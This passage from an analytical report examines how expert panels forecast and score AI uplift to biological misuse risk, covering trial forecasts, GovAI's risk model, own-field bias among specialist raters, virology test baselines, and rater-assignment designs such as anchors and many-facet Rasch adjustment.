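The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Every group overestimated how much AI would help. The trial's designers had also been too optimistic about the novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that they chose the trial's size by assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it.

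With only four successes in the AI group, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 2% to 13%. The overall forecast of 27% was clearly too high, while the forecast of 12% for the internet-only group was compatible with the result. The ranking of the three groups of forecasters is less certain. None of the differences Parry and colleagues tested between groups was statistically significant, although the same order appeared in more than 75% of their simulated resamples. Seventeen virologists and one trial are not enough to show that virologists are worse forecasters.

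Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a written examination and overestimated how well it would do as a laboratory assistant. Many of them may have assumed that the two abilities would arrive at about the same time. If so, they shared the error, and a larger panel would have made it too.

By the time of the second survey, o3 had met the virology condition that had raised the first panel's median to 1.5%, yet the new panel's median was back at 0.3%, even though its definition of an outbreak was slightly broader and included one causing $1 trillion in damage. The respondents may have been different people, some may not have known about o3, and the first panel had been imagining a result in early 2026. Still, the lower median is a reason to be wary of the 1.5%, because experts may react much more strongly to a milestone they imagine than to one that has already happened.

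After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a follow-up survey lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. The range of estimates narrowed considerably, but respondents had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so it is unclear which caused the narrowing.

Active Site could test the respondents' predictions again by repeating the trial. They predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if it were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

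### From one probability to a chain of them

Experts can also estimate the probability of each step leading to an outcome, and these can be multiplied together, instead of estimating the final number directly. The US Department of Homeland Security did this on a large scale in its 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment, which used a long tree of events for 28 biological agents and relied on experts for many of the probabilities. A National Research Council committee reviewed the assessment in 2008 and advised against basing decisions on it until the department had corrected the assessment's faults. The committee wanted a simpler model. It also objected that terrorists adapt and may take another route if defenders block one, so experts can't sensibly assign each branch a fixed probability, as they might for the failure of a valve in a power station.

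GovAI cites that critique and draws similar advice from the wider literature, recommending that modelers keep the model simple, discuss the threat in words as well, and represent a range of expert opinion. Its own model covers one scenario, in which an individual or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. It compares the present with a future in which AI has passed two thresholds. First, in a trial, AI enables an additional 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. Second, a panel of judges gives plans written with AI's help an average of 7 out of 9 on RAND's scale. The risk estimate therefore relies on another panel's score, including any errors in it.

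The table gives GovAI's central values, with the AI scenario after the arrow where it differs. The last row multiplies the figures above it.

| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would get past other obstacles, including the police | 67% | 26% | 26% |
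| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that an attempt starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Contribution to yearly risk | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |

GovAI labels the third row as the share who would be caught, but its arithmetic works only if the row shows the share who get through. The contributions add up to 0.16% now and 1.14% with AI, close to the 0.15% and 1.05% from GovAI's simulations.

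Setting out the steps shows that nearly half of the increase comes from an assumption about motives. GovAI assumes that twice as many graduates and others would try, reasoning that people are more willing to attempt something they expect to succeed at. This is plausible, but no test of an AI model could show it. Without the doubling, the yearly risk in the AI scenario would be about 0.7%.

GovAI's headline figures are medians, and the ranges around them are wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% now and from 0.15% to 12.75% with AI. Anyone using the model for cost-benefit analysis needs the means. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal, meaning symmetrical on a scale where each step multiplies the risk by the same amount, the means are about 0.35% and 2.6%. GovAI also describes 2,000 deaths a year as the expected number at present, but this is the median of its simulations, and the mean would be roughly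 four times as high.

### What GovAI's reviewers disputed

The six experts and five superforecasters read a draft, spent about five hours on their own estimates, and could revise them after seeing a summary of everyone's answers. GovAI tried to choose experts who disagreed. For some steps, two reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap.

GovAI calls the six expert reviewers' medians similar to its own. That is fair for the level of risk but less so for the increase, which is what a developer deciding whether to add safeguards mainly cares about. The reviewers' median tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6% a year, while GovAI's estimate rose sevenfold. Their median for yearly deaths rose from 5,000 to 7,000, while GovAI's estimate rose from 2,000 to 14,000. Much of the difference arose early in the chain, in the number of capable people. GovAI thought AI would raise that number from 89,000 to 981,000, while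 the reviewers' median rose from 75,000 to only 350,000.

GovAI published the reviewers' comments without names, so the experts' objections are mixed with the superforecasters'. Four reviewers thought people with technical degrees were less likely to turn to terrorism, and two argued the opposite. Some declined to raise the number of people who would try, and one called raising it too speculative. Five doubted that the quantity in the table's third row was useful to estimate, and one reviewer could not separate it from laboratory skill. Another worried that the procedure would compound errors, adding, "I lose track of what I think as I work through."

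The last complaint has some merit, because multiplying steps helps when each step is easier to judge than the whole, and the number of people who might attempt such an attack is hardly easier. GovAI partly anticipated this problem by letting reviewers give an overall estimate that differed from the model's result. Several did, mostly by modest amounts.

The agreement between GovAI and the Forecasting Research Institute is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because GovAI used the institute's 2025 survey as evidence for several steps, and the institute recommended the five superforecasters based on their answers to that survey. One of the six experts, Gary Ackerman, co-authored the 2015 Delphi study. The field is so small that the same people are bound to reappear. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) discusses whether language models could stand in for human experts and notes that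 human groups diverge so much that the baseline for comparison is uncertain.

### From capability to risk

People who forecast capability accurately still disagreed about risk. Parry and colleagues picked out the 15 people whose forecasts of the trial were most accurate. Their median estimate of the probability of a large outbreak was 0.18%, not far from everyone else's, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%.

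The respondents thought that risk increased with capability. Their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of novices succeeded at the core tasks with AI, and 1.3% if 50% did. It makes sense that the estimated risk rose only about fourfold when the share of successful novices rose tenfold, because some of the risk comes from laboratory accidents and from skilled people who don't need the help.

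Safeguards can affect a risk estimate as much as the capability itself. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With protections against misuse of the models and compulsory screening of DNA orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%. Two panels that agree on what a model can do could therefore give risk estimates that differ threefold because they assumed different safeguards.

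Estimating risk also takes knowledge that a virologist may lack. Anterola and colleagues want panels to include specialists in biological weapons and people who work in biodefence, because judging a threat means judging the barriers at each stage. International Security's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* criticises many US assessments for focusing on narrow technical details and neglecting the social factors that affect terrorism. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), by SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, has experts translate capability levels into probabilities for a risk model, because no formula does this directly.

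Capability judgements are most informative when they are low. If a tool can't help anyone past a step that an attacker would otherwise fail, it adds nothing to the risk by that route, whatever the attacker's motives. When the judgement is high, the risk also depends on the other factors in the chain, of which the least understood is how many people would try.

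## What happens when experts judge their own field

Organisers usually send an item to people who know its field, as Amazon did with its technical experts and the Belgian pollution project did with its whole panel. This is sensible, but it can change the scores. A virologist may rate a virology tool higher or lower because it comes from their own field. The own-field effect is the size of that shift.

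The case for matching judges to their own field is that outsiders can miss a fatal error in a laboratory plan that reads well, where a specialist would recognise it. Amazon's operational experts, for example, barely distinguished between the chemical, biological and radiological plans that its technical experts scored very differently. Expertise in another field may not help much. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) summarises earlier research which found that experts notice far more than other people do within their own domain, but perform much worse when they extrapolate beyond it, sometimes worse than a simple formula.

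Matching experts to their specialty doesn't seem to make them agree more, though. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews of grant applications at four Norwegian funders. They expected hand-picked specialists to agree more than general panel members did, but the specialists agreed slightly less. All four funders match applications to expertise to some extent, so the study compares close matching with looser matching. The result still suggests that matching has to be justified by accuracy, which biological panels can rarely check.

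### Four ways a specialist's score can shift

People often choose a field because they fear or value something. Someone who thinks engineered pandemics are the greatest threat to humanity may go into biosecurity, and someone who expects protein design to cure diseases may become a protein designer. If an organiser asks the biosecurity expert about pandemics and the protein designer about protein design tools, the biosecurity expert is likely to report more danger, even if the evidence on both is equally good. Years of study won't necessarily close this gap, because it existed before either of them entered their field.

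Specialists also know what goes wrong in their field, which lowers the danger scores they give. A virologist who has spent months failing to grow a difficult virus will doubt that a beginner could do it with a chatbot's help. That doubt is often right, and it is much of the reason for hiring a virologist. But it distorts the comparison when specialists score one category of tools and generalists score another, because only the specialists mark tools down for hidden difficulties. Long experience can also raise scores, by making hard skills feel easy. The virologists who forecast the Active Site trial overestimated the novices' performance by more than any other group did.

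Experts can also have a stake in the answer. A high danger score can lead to restrictions on a tool, so a scientist whose work depends on open access to it has a reason to score it low, while someone whose funding depends on concern about biological weapons has a reason to score it high. These interests can bias even honest experts, because people tend to resolve their doubts in favor of the answer that suits them.

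Finally, an expert who sees only one kind of tool can't compare it with other kinds. Suppose that, on a common scale from 1 to 5, the tools in one category range from 1 to 3 and those in another from 3 to 5. If each group of specialists uses the whole scale for its own tools, both sets of scores will range from 1 to 5 and have similar averages. The scores will then overstate the danger of the milder category and understate the danger of the more dangerous one.

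These influences can push one expert's judgment in opposite directions. A virologist may fear pandemics more than most people do but also know better how hard it is to cause one, and the score alone won't show which mattered more. The net effect may also depend on the question. The same virologist could put a high probability on a catastrophic attack this decade and still dismiss every novice's plan as hopeless.

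If every field had the same own-field effect, the ranking of tools would stay the same, but all the scores would shift relative to any fixed threshold. When the effects differ between fields, the ranking can also be wrong. If virologists score their own tools half a point too low and protein designers score theirs half a point too high, a virology tool has to be more than one point more dangerous than a protein design tool to rank above it.

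### The 272-expert Delphi study

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts about 24 kinds of risk, in three rounds in late 2025. Participants estimated the likely harm only for risks in which they said they had expertise, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency in AI systems.

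Eighty-four raters assessed weapons and cyberattacks, the category that includes biological weapons. On average, they gave a 21% chance of catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, within five years if nobody took additional measures against AI risks. The 95% confidence interval was 15% to 27.5%, but it does not show whether people who study weapons are more worried than equally well-informed people who don't.

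Saeri and colleagues themselves warn that experts may have "particularly heightened levels of concern" in their own areas, and that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Worried volunteers could raise the estimates for all 24 risks, while experts' heightened concern about their own areas could raise some estimates more than others and so change the order. The averages matched forecasting platforms only to within a factor of ten, so that comparison would not show whether such concern had doubled an estimate.

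"Own field" was also broad in this study. The average participant declared expertise in about eight of the 24 risks, according to the published counts. A computer security specialist could reasonably claim expertise in weapons and cyberattacks without knowing any biology, so the 84 raters cannot all be counted as experts on biological weapons.

Saeri and colleagues asked one question that seems to offer a check on the specialists' view. Every participant, whatever their expertise, could choose up to three top concerns from all 24 risks. The weapons and cyberattacks risk was chosen most often, by 26.8% of participants, and was also among the risks rated most severe. This does not necessarily mean that outsiders confirmed the specialists' view.

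But the outsiders' answers are mixed with the specialists'. At most 73 people chose weapons and cyberattacks as a top concern, fewer than the 84 who had declared expertise in that area, so in principle the specialists could have cast every vote. They almost certainly didn't, but the total doesn't show how many they cast. The two questions also measured different things. For severity, participants spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm. For top concerns, they each had three choices, however worried they were.

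The rankings by top concern and by severity sometimes disagreed. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use, for example, came eighth among top concerns but 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's expertise may have stood out more to them, or that the severity scale did not capture something they cared about. Alternatively, the 111 people with declared expertise in overreliance may consider it less severe than outsiders do.

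The study's data are public, so anyone who can link the choices to declared expertise could make a better comparison. If, for example, 60% of the weapons specialists and 12% of everyone else had chosen weapons and cyberattacks, field and concern would clearly be correlated. The correlation wouldn't show whether the specialists were worried because of what they had learned or had entered the field because they were worried.

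### Doctors who rate their own procedures

Medicine has studied this problem for longer, because panels of doctors often decide when a treatment is appropriate, and some members provide that treatment. *Impact of varying panel membership on ratings of appropriateness in consensus panels* (Coulter, Adams and Shekelle, 1995) compares two RAND panels that rated spinal manipulation for low back pain, one with both medical doctors and chiropractors and the other with only chiropractors.

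*A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) covered 22 studies comparing participants within a group and 30 comparing groups. Practitioners who performed a procedure tended to emphasise its appropriateness more than those who did not. Speciality was the only participant characteristic with much general evidence of an effect. Participants' country, for example, made no consistent difference.

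Self-interest and knowledge could each explain this difference. Surgeons earn their living from surgery, but they also see which patients recover. Both explanations also fit another of the review's findings, that people whose work was subject to performance criteria were more critical of those criteria than other people were. Those people had an interest in criticizing the criteria, but people measured by a criterion also learn where it misleads. The direction of the difference can't show which explanation is right.

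Many of these studies also treated each rating as independent. One doctor may give hundreds of ratings, all influenced by the same training and outlook, so a study of nine doctors contains much less information than the number of ratings suggests. The pattern has appeared often enough to be believable, but individual studies probably overstated their precision.

A mixed panel's combined ratings can hide disagreement between specialists and other members. Herrin, Etchason and colleagues (1997), in *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness*, examined a nine-member RAND panel on surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery. The panel's combined ratings differed markedly from the recommendations of vascular surgeons' professional societies. The vascular surgeons on the panel agreed with those societies significantly more than the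 other members did, which explained the discrepancy. The combined ratings alone would not have revealed this split by speciality. If all nine members had been vascular surgeons, the ratings would probably have looked like a consensus in favour of the societies' position.

Hutchings and Raine prefer multi-speciality groups because these groups can consider a wider range of opinions. That is reasonable, but a wider range doesn't guarantee accuracy. If the surgeons are right about an operation, adding doctors who don't perform it will make the combined rating less accurate.

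It is unclear whether the effect found in medicine would raise or lower scores in biology. A scientist who thinks highly of a tool might call it powerful, which raises its capability score, or harmless, which lowers its danger score. In a composite score like the Global Risk Index's, the same scientist could do both.

### Grant reviewers who know the topic

The strongest evidence comes from grant review, where one experiment randomly assigned proposals to evaluators. Boudreau and colleagues ran it at a US medical school that was awarding money for research on a hormone-related disease. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers as evaluators. About a third had published on the disease, another third had only co-authored papers with someone who had, and the rest had done neither. Each scored about 15 of the 150 proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact. The evaluators worked alone, and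 they and the applicants did not know one another's names.

A librarian assigned standard subject keywords to each proposal, and Boudreau and colleagues compared these with the keywords of each evaluator's own publications. The evaluators closest to a proposal's topic scored it about one point lower than the most distant evaluators did (0.9 or 1.1 points, depending on whether the model allowed for some evaluators being harsher overall). Nearly every evaluator tended to give lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. The effect is large, since the scores had a standard deviation of only 1.7 points after Boudreau and colleagues removed overall differences between proposals and between evaluators.

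Their explanation is that specialists notice more in a proposal, mostly faults. Any medical researcher can see a proposal's promise, but its weaknesses may be visible only to someone who has tried something similar. They also considered rivalry, since a specialist may compete with the applicant for money. But scores fell steadily as the evaluator's own work got closer to the proposal, with no sudden drop for the closest work, and the effect did not depend on the evaluator's seniority. This makes rivalry less likely but doesn't rule it out, because competition could also increase gradually with closeness.

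Distant evaluators' scores varied no more than those of close evaluators. If outsiders were simply guessing, their scores should have varied more, so an organiser can't assume that outsiders add only random error.

When Boudreau and colleagues re-ranked the 150 proposals using only the scores of the evaluators closest to each proposal's field, proposals moved by about 32 places on average. Some of that movement would have happened without any own-field effect, because a ranking based on fewer scores is less stable. They interpret the specialists' ranking as more discerning, especially among the best proposals. They may be right, but nobody knew the proposals' real quality, so the specialists' lower marks could reflect better judgement or excessive severity.

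Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, found a similar pattern in ordinary reviews, where reviewers could see the applicants' names. Two reviewers independently scored each of 725 biomedical applications and rated their own expertise. Those who claimed more expertise tended to be harsher.

This is weaker evidence about the cause. The organisers had chosen reviewers for their knowledge, and 90% rated themselves 1 or 2 on a scale where 1 was the most expert and 5 the least, so there were few outsiders to compare them with. Finding many faults in an application may also make a reviewer feel more expert afterwards. Gallo and colleagues found that the seniority of reviewers and applicants could influence the relationship, which they take as a hint that social networks matter.

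A study by Li of committees at the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, found that applicants were more likely to receive money if committee members had cited their work. The committees' decisions about these applicants also matched a citation-based measure of research quality more closely. These connections therefore seem to have made the committees both better informed and more favourable. Excluding everyone with a connection to the applicant might have removed some favouritism, but also some knowledge.

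One difference is that Li's committees knew who the applicants were. This can't fully explain the results, because Gallo and colleagues' reviewers also knew and were still harsher on work close to their own. Li's committees also discussed the applications together, so an enthusiastic member could have persuaded the others. Finally, Li measured whether reviewers had cited the applicant, which is different from working on the same topic. Reviewers may be harsh on work in their own subject but still favor colleagues whose work they respect.

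Biological panels can resemble either case. Like Boudreau and colleagues' evaluators, people who grade anonymous misuse plans judge whether a written proposal would work without knowing who wrote it. Specialists might therefore rate the plans as less workable, and so less dangerous, than other scientists would. People who score a published biological tool often know who built it and may have worked with them, which is closer to the situation Li studied.

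An effect as large as the one Boudreau and colleagues found would matter most in Amazon's comparisons between fields. Far fewer biological plans than chemical ones reached the standard of a teacher with a PhD, and part of that gap could be due to biologists judging their own field more harshly than chemists judge theirs.

### The Virology Capabilities Test's human baseline

Matching also affects tests that compare AI models with people. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports human scores on its Virology Capabilities Test. Each virologist answered a subset of the 322 questions tailored to their declared areas of expertise, because SecureBio wanted to know how virologists perform on methods they consider among their strongest, rather than on any method in virology. They scored 22.1% on average.

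Matching presumably raised that figure, since a virologist should do better on familiar techniques. This makes the baseline harder for a model to beat and strengthens the conclusion that OpenAI's o3 outperformed most of the virologists. It also means that a typical virologist would probably score below 22.1% on the whole test, so the figure is likely to overstate the general ability of people with virology PhDs, at least on this kind of question.

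The virologists also answered different subsets of the questions, and some subsets may have been harder than others, so comparing o3's 43.8% on the whole test with the virologists' 22.1% is slightly misleading. SecureBio also made a fairer comparison by scoring o3 on the same subsets, and o3 did better than 94% of the virologists.

SecureBio reports no scores for virologists outside their own areas, so it is unknown how much matching questions to those areas helped. *ChemExplain* (2026), a test of chemical reasoning, provides limited evidence from another field. Eight chemists averaged 73.3% on the same 600 questions, while one of them scored 94.1% within his own domain. The 21-point gap may overstate the benefit of matching, since that chemist may have been better than the others at everything. Comparing his score in his domain with his score on the remaining questions would be more informative.

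Low scores on the virology test don't necessarily mean that specialists are bad at their work. The answer to each question is the consensus of a few virologists, so another virologist can lose marks by disagreeing with them. SecureBio interprets the results as showing that individual experts were worse than expected at identifying the expert consensus, while the leading models were surprisingly good at it.

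The conditions of a test can also lower a human baseline. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's article recalls that researchers with a failed experiment would usually ask several colleagues for advice. For the expert baseline in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. Excluding colleagues makes sense for measuring one person's ability, but a specialist does worse alone than with colleagues to consult.

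Developers report several other figures for expert performance. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a human average of 40% on a separate set of 350 virology questions from SecureBio, nearly twice the 22.1%. Because the questions were different, this gap doesn't show the effect of matching questions to expertise. According to Reflection AI, a score of 31% on SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test exceeds the median of biologists who answered questions tailored to their own expertise. That test covers pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use as weapons.

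A model that scores 35% would be above two of these three human figures and below the third. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting such tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) therefore ask developers to disclose when people answered only questions that matched their expertise.

### Whether anyone has measured the effect in biology

None of the biological assessments described so far measured the own-field effect, and no known published study has done so. Neither SecureBio nor Amazon reported specialists' scores outside their own fields, and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 panel had too few people in each speciality for a useful comparison.

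Organisers therefore have no correction to apply. They can't use the one-point effect from Boudreau and colleagues, because those evaluators were all accomplished medical researchers at one school, scoring the promise of research rather than its danger. A biodefence panel may include a virologist, a software engineer and a former police officer, whose expertise differs much more. The effect could be larger on such a panel, or go in the opposite direction.

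The 2015 Delphi study came closest to testing whether experts judge their own field differently. Biologists and non-biologists answered the same questions about bioweapons, and the biologists often gave lower estimates. But biologists might be cautious in general and give low estimates for every kind of attack. To tell these explanations apart, the organisers would also have had to ask both groups about something outside biology, such as chemical weapons, and check whether the gap between them changed.

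## Assigning experts so that field and judge can be told apart

The organiser decides who scores what before scoring begins, and whether the panel can measure the own-field effect depends on that decision. In a nested design, only virologists score the virology tools and only protein designers score the protein design tools. In a crossed design, the same experts score tools in every category. Amazon's technical scoring was nested, because different people judged the biological, chemical and radiological plans.

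### The parts of a score

A simple model of one expert's score for one tool has five parts:

score = overall level + category + rater severity + own-field effect + random error

The overall level is the average danger of all the tools, and the category term is how far a category truly lies above or below it. Rater severity is how much higher or lower than other experts this person scores everything. The own-field effect enters only when the tool belongs to the expert's own field. Random error covers the rest. (A full analysis also gives each tool its own term, but category averages are enough here.)

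If an organiser averages the scores that specialists give their own category, the random error shrinks and the other four parts stay. Subtracting one category's average from another's removes the overall level and leaves this:

observed difference = difference between categories + difference in severity + difference in own-field effects

The organiser knows the left side but none of the three terms on the right. No statistical method can separate those terms, because any change in one can be cancelled by a change in another.

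Suppose the true level of danger, on a scale from 1 to 5, is 3.0 for protein design tools and 3.5 for virology tools. Both groups of specialists are equally severe, but the protein designers score their own tools 0.8 too high and the virologists score theirs 0.2 too low. The observed averages are then 3.8 and 3.3, so the less dangerous category scores half a point higher.

Adding fifty specialists to each category leaves the order reversed and makes the mistake look more reliable. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, then with four specialists per category the half-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 1.4 points, and a careful organiser would call the result inconclusive. With 54 per category, the margin is 0.4 points and the wrong order is statistically significant.

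Exams can have the same problem. *Nested facet designs*, a guide from the rating-analysis software maker Winsteps, describes an exam in which each candidate answers one of seven essay questions. If Mary scores higher than George, she may be more able or may have had an easier question. If the organisers assigned candidates to questions at random, Winsteps suggests treating the groups who answered each question as equally able on average. A biological panel can't do the same for its experts, because virologists aren't assigned to virology at random. Nor can it treat the categories as equally dangerous, because how dangerous they are is what the panel is meant to judge.

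### Why two fields are not enough

Now suppose both groups score both categories, and we add a group of immunologists and a few tools from outside both fields. The table shows the averages, without random error, assuming the outside tools have a true level of 2.5.

| | Protein design tools | Virology tools | Outside tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein designers | 3.8 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Virologists | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
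| Immunologists | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

When protein designers and virologists score their own and each other's tools, each group rates its own category 0.3 points higher. Adding the two gaps gives 0.6, the sum of the own-field effects (0.8 and −0.2). Severity cancels because each gap compares scores from the same group, and the true difference between the categories cancels because the two gaps are measured in opposite directions.

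These four averages are enough to calculate only the sum of the own-field effects, not each effect separately. Averaging the two groups' scores gives both categories 3.4, which wrongly makes them look equally dangerous. The same four numbers would appear if the categories were equally dangerous, each group favoured its own field by 0.3, and protein designers scored everything half a point higher than virologists did.

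Neither type of tool is in the immunologists' own field, so the difference between their scores for the two is the true difference, however severely they score. They score protein design tools 0.5 below virology tools, while the protein designers score them 0.3 above, so the protein designers' own-field effect is 0.8. The same comparison gives −0.2 for the virologists.

The outside tools, called anchor items, can serve the same purpose without a third group. Both groups average 2.5 on them, so the groups are equally severe. If the other explanation were true, the protein designers would have scored the anchors half a point higher.

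Both remedies need people or tools that are really outside the field. Boudreau and colleagues found that scores shifted steadily with an evaluator's distance from the topic, so an immunologist who studies viral infections may show part of the same own-field effect as the virologists.

To check a panel of any size, the organiser can cross out every score that an expert gave in their own field and see whether the remaining scores still link all the categories through shared experts. If they do, the organiser can estimate each field's own-field effect. Two fields are too few for this, but three are enough if their experts all score one another's tools, so the organiser doesn't have to recruit a separate group of outsiders.

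The check extends a result about assessors' severity. In *Calibration with confidence*, MacKay, Kenna and colleagues (2015) showed that scores can be put on one scale only if the network linking assessors to items has no disconnected parts. They also warned that dividing a subject into fields and judging each separately tends to create artificial jumps at the boundaries.

### How many anchors, and what they miss

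Keele University's medical school has tried anchors on nested groups of examiners. In *Using video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment (VESCA)*, Yeates, Maluf and colleagues (2023) filmed some students during a practical exam held at two hospitals, then asked examiners from both to score the same films. Of the eight groups of examiners, the most generous would have given the same student 6.9% more of the available marks than the strictest. The group with the lowest raw average was not the strictest.

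Only 47% of the possible film scores came in, so the exact figure is shaky.

An earlier Keele analysis, *Determining the influence of different linking patterns* (Yeates, McCray and colleagues, 2022), tested how much the number of anchor films matters. It started with four films per examiner and recalculated the students' adjustments with fewer. The typical correlation with the original adjustments was 0.93 with three films, 0.85 with two and 0.52 with one. These correlations are inflated because the smaller sets were part of the original four. When two pairs with no film in common were compared, the typical correlation between their adjustments was only 0.58, so two anchors are too few.

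DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023) found in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs* that when the budget allows only one rating for most items, it is best to have every rater score the same linking set. For a biological panel, that set should contain only tools that all the experts can follow, because MacKay and colleagues warn that calibrating assessors on common items works poorly when the items range beyond any one assessor's expertise.

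Anchors alone are not enough for a nested panel, though. They show who scores high in general, which was the main worry at Keele. But if virologists score only virology tools and the anchors, their own-field effect still cannot be separated from the danger of virology tools.

### Adjusting for severity

The usual statistical tool for this is the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the items' levels and the raters' severity together. Yeates and McCray (2024), in *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences*, give its general form. Adapted to tools, it reads:

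log(chance of score k ÷ chance of score k − 1) = danger of the tool − severity of the rater − difficulty of step k

The last term allows the step from 4 to 5 to be harder than the step from 1 to 2. The model subtracts severity because a severe examiner gives low marks. On a danger scale, a severe rater needs more convincing before giving a high score.

The model cannot repair a nested design. According to Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, when the data fall into unconnected subsets, the software reports one of infinitely many solutions that fit equally well. An organiser who misses the warning still gets adjusted scores that look normal. Winsteps advises analysing the data as they come in and moving some judges between panels if unconnected subsets appear.

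The standard model also has no own-field effect. It assumes each rater is equally severe on everything, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls potentially unrealistic when raters' bias differs from subject to subject. The organiser has to add a term for scores in the rater's own field, and needs crossed scores to estimate it.

Adjustment can also make scores worse. Yeates and McCray simulated exams in which they knew every student's true performance. When groups of examiners differed in severity by 20% of the scale, adjusting the scores of a 12-station exam removed 71% of the error. When the groups did not differ, adjustment increased the error by 2% in that exam and by 42% in an 18-station exam. The estimates of severity contain random error, and subtracting them adds that error to the scores.

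They advise keeping the raw scores when groups differ by less than about 10% of the scale, which would be 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The threshold comes from medical exams and is only a rough guide for tools.

With few raters per item, the result can depend on how the scores are analysed. MacKay and colleagues reanalysed an adapted set of scores for 43 grant proposals, each graded by two of 11 assessors. Correcting for how severely each assessor graded replaced four of the top ten proposals. The data gave no strong reason to prefer the corrected list to the original, and they concluded that the assessment had needed a better design.

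### What partial overlap made measurable in Ideation Arena

Full crossing is rarely practical, but some overlap may arise without much planning. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) asked 105 computer scientists to compare research ideas from 24 AI systems in anonymous pairs. Each pair went to someone who had declared expertise in its topic. Many judges had declared several fields, so at least two people independently reviewed 1,675 of the pairs. These reviews made up 3,888 of the more than 6,000 comparisons.

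That overlap allowed Chen and colleagues to measure agreement between judges. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was about 0.60 on all five criteria. Judges gave the same verdict on overall quality 56.8% of the time. These two figures are hard to reconcile, since ties were uncommon and 57% agreement would normally mean an alpha well below 0.60.

A small panel can do this too. In a biology pilot, four experts each made about 50 comparisons, some of them shared, and average agreement was 54%.

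None of this measures the own-field effect, because the experts whose judgments overlapped had all said the topic was in their field. The effect also matters less in this study than it would in a ranking of biological tools. All the AI systems wrote ideas for the same tasks, so a judge who is generous to their own field is generous to both ideas in a pair. A virology tool has no counterpart in protein design, so the full effect would show up in its score.

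### Choosing at random among competent experts

Some computer science conferences partly randomise who reviews which paper, so that colluding reviewers can't count on getting each other's work. The organisers cap the chance that a given reviewer gets a given paper, and software finds the best assignment within that limit. Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues studied two such cases in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023), including a workshop with 95 papers and 35 reviewers where the cap was 50%. They estimated that randomising reduced review quality very little, as measured by reviewers' own reports of their expertise and confidence.

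Random assignment would give a biological panel a different benefit. If chance decides which competent expert gets a tool, the organiser can't send the most worrying tools to the most worried people, even by accident. But if "competent" means only virologists for virology tools, judges are still nested within fields. Boudreau and colleagues could measure an effect because their pool was broad. They had 142 evaluators and randomly assigned 2,130 of the 21,300 possible pairs of evaluator and proposal, so a tenth of a full crossing was enough with that many evaluators.

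### What each design costs

The table applies these designs to 24 tools in four categories, with two experts from each field. The last column gives the 95% margin on one field's own-field effect, assuming that scores scatter by 1 point and that both specialists in a field have the same effect.

| Design | Ratings | Tools per expert | What the organiser can separate | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
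| Nested, two specialists per tool | 48 | 6 | Tools within one category | Cannot be estimated |
| Nested, plus three anchors for everyone | 72 | 9 | Also rater severity | Cannot be estimated |
| Two specialists and one outsider per tool | 72 | 9 | Also categories and own-field effects | ±1.5 |
| Two specialists and two outsiders per tool | 96 | 12 | The same | ±1.1 |
| Four competent experts per tool, chosen at random | 96 | About 12 | The same, if the pool crosses fields | Depends on the draw |
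| Fully crossed | 192 | 24 | The same | ±0.8 |

Statistical adjustment needs no extra ratings, but it can separate the effects of field and judge only as far as the design allows. The anchors and the single outsider require the same number of extra ratings, and the outsider is more useful for comparing categories.

Designs with far fewer ratings are possible when the judges' severity is the only concern. Winsteps' *Judging Plans and Experimental Designs* describes a case in which 12 judges scored every essay by 32 students, producing 1,152 ratings. A minimal plan with 96 ratings still puts everyone on one scale, though with low precision.

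### Whether outsiders add too much error

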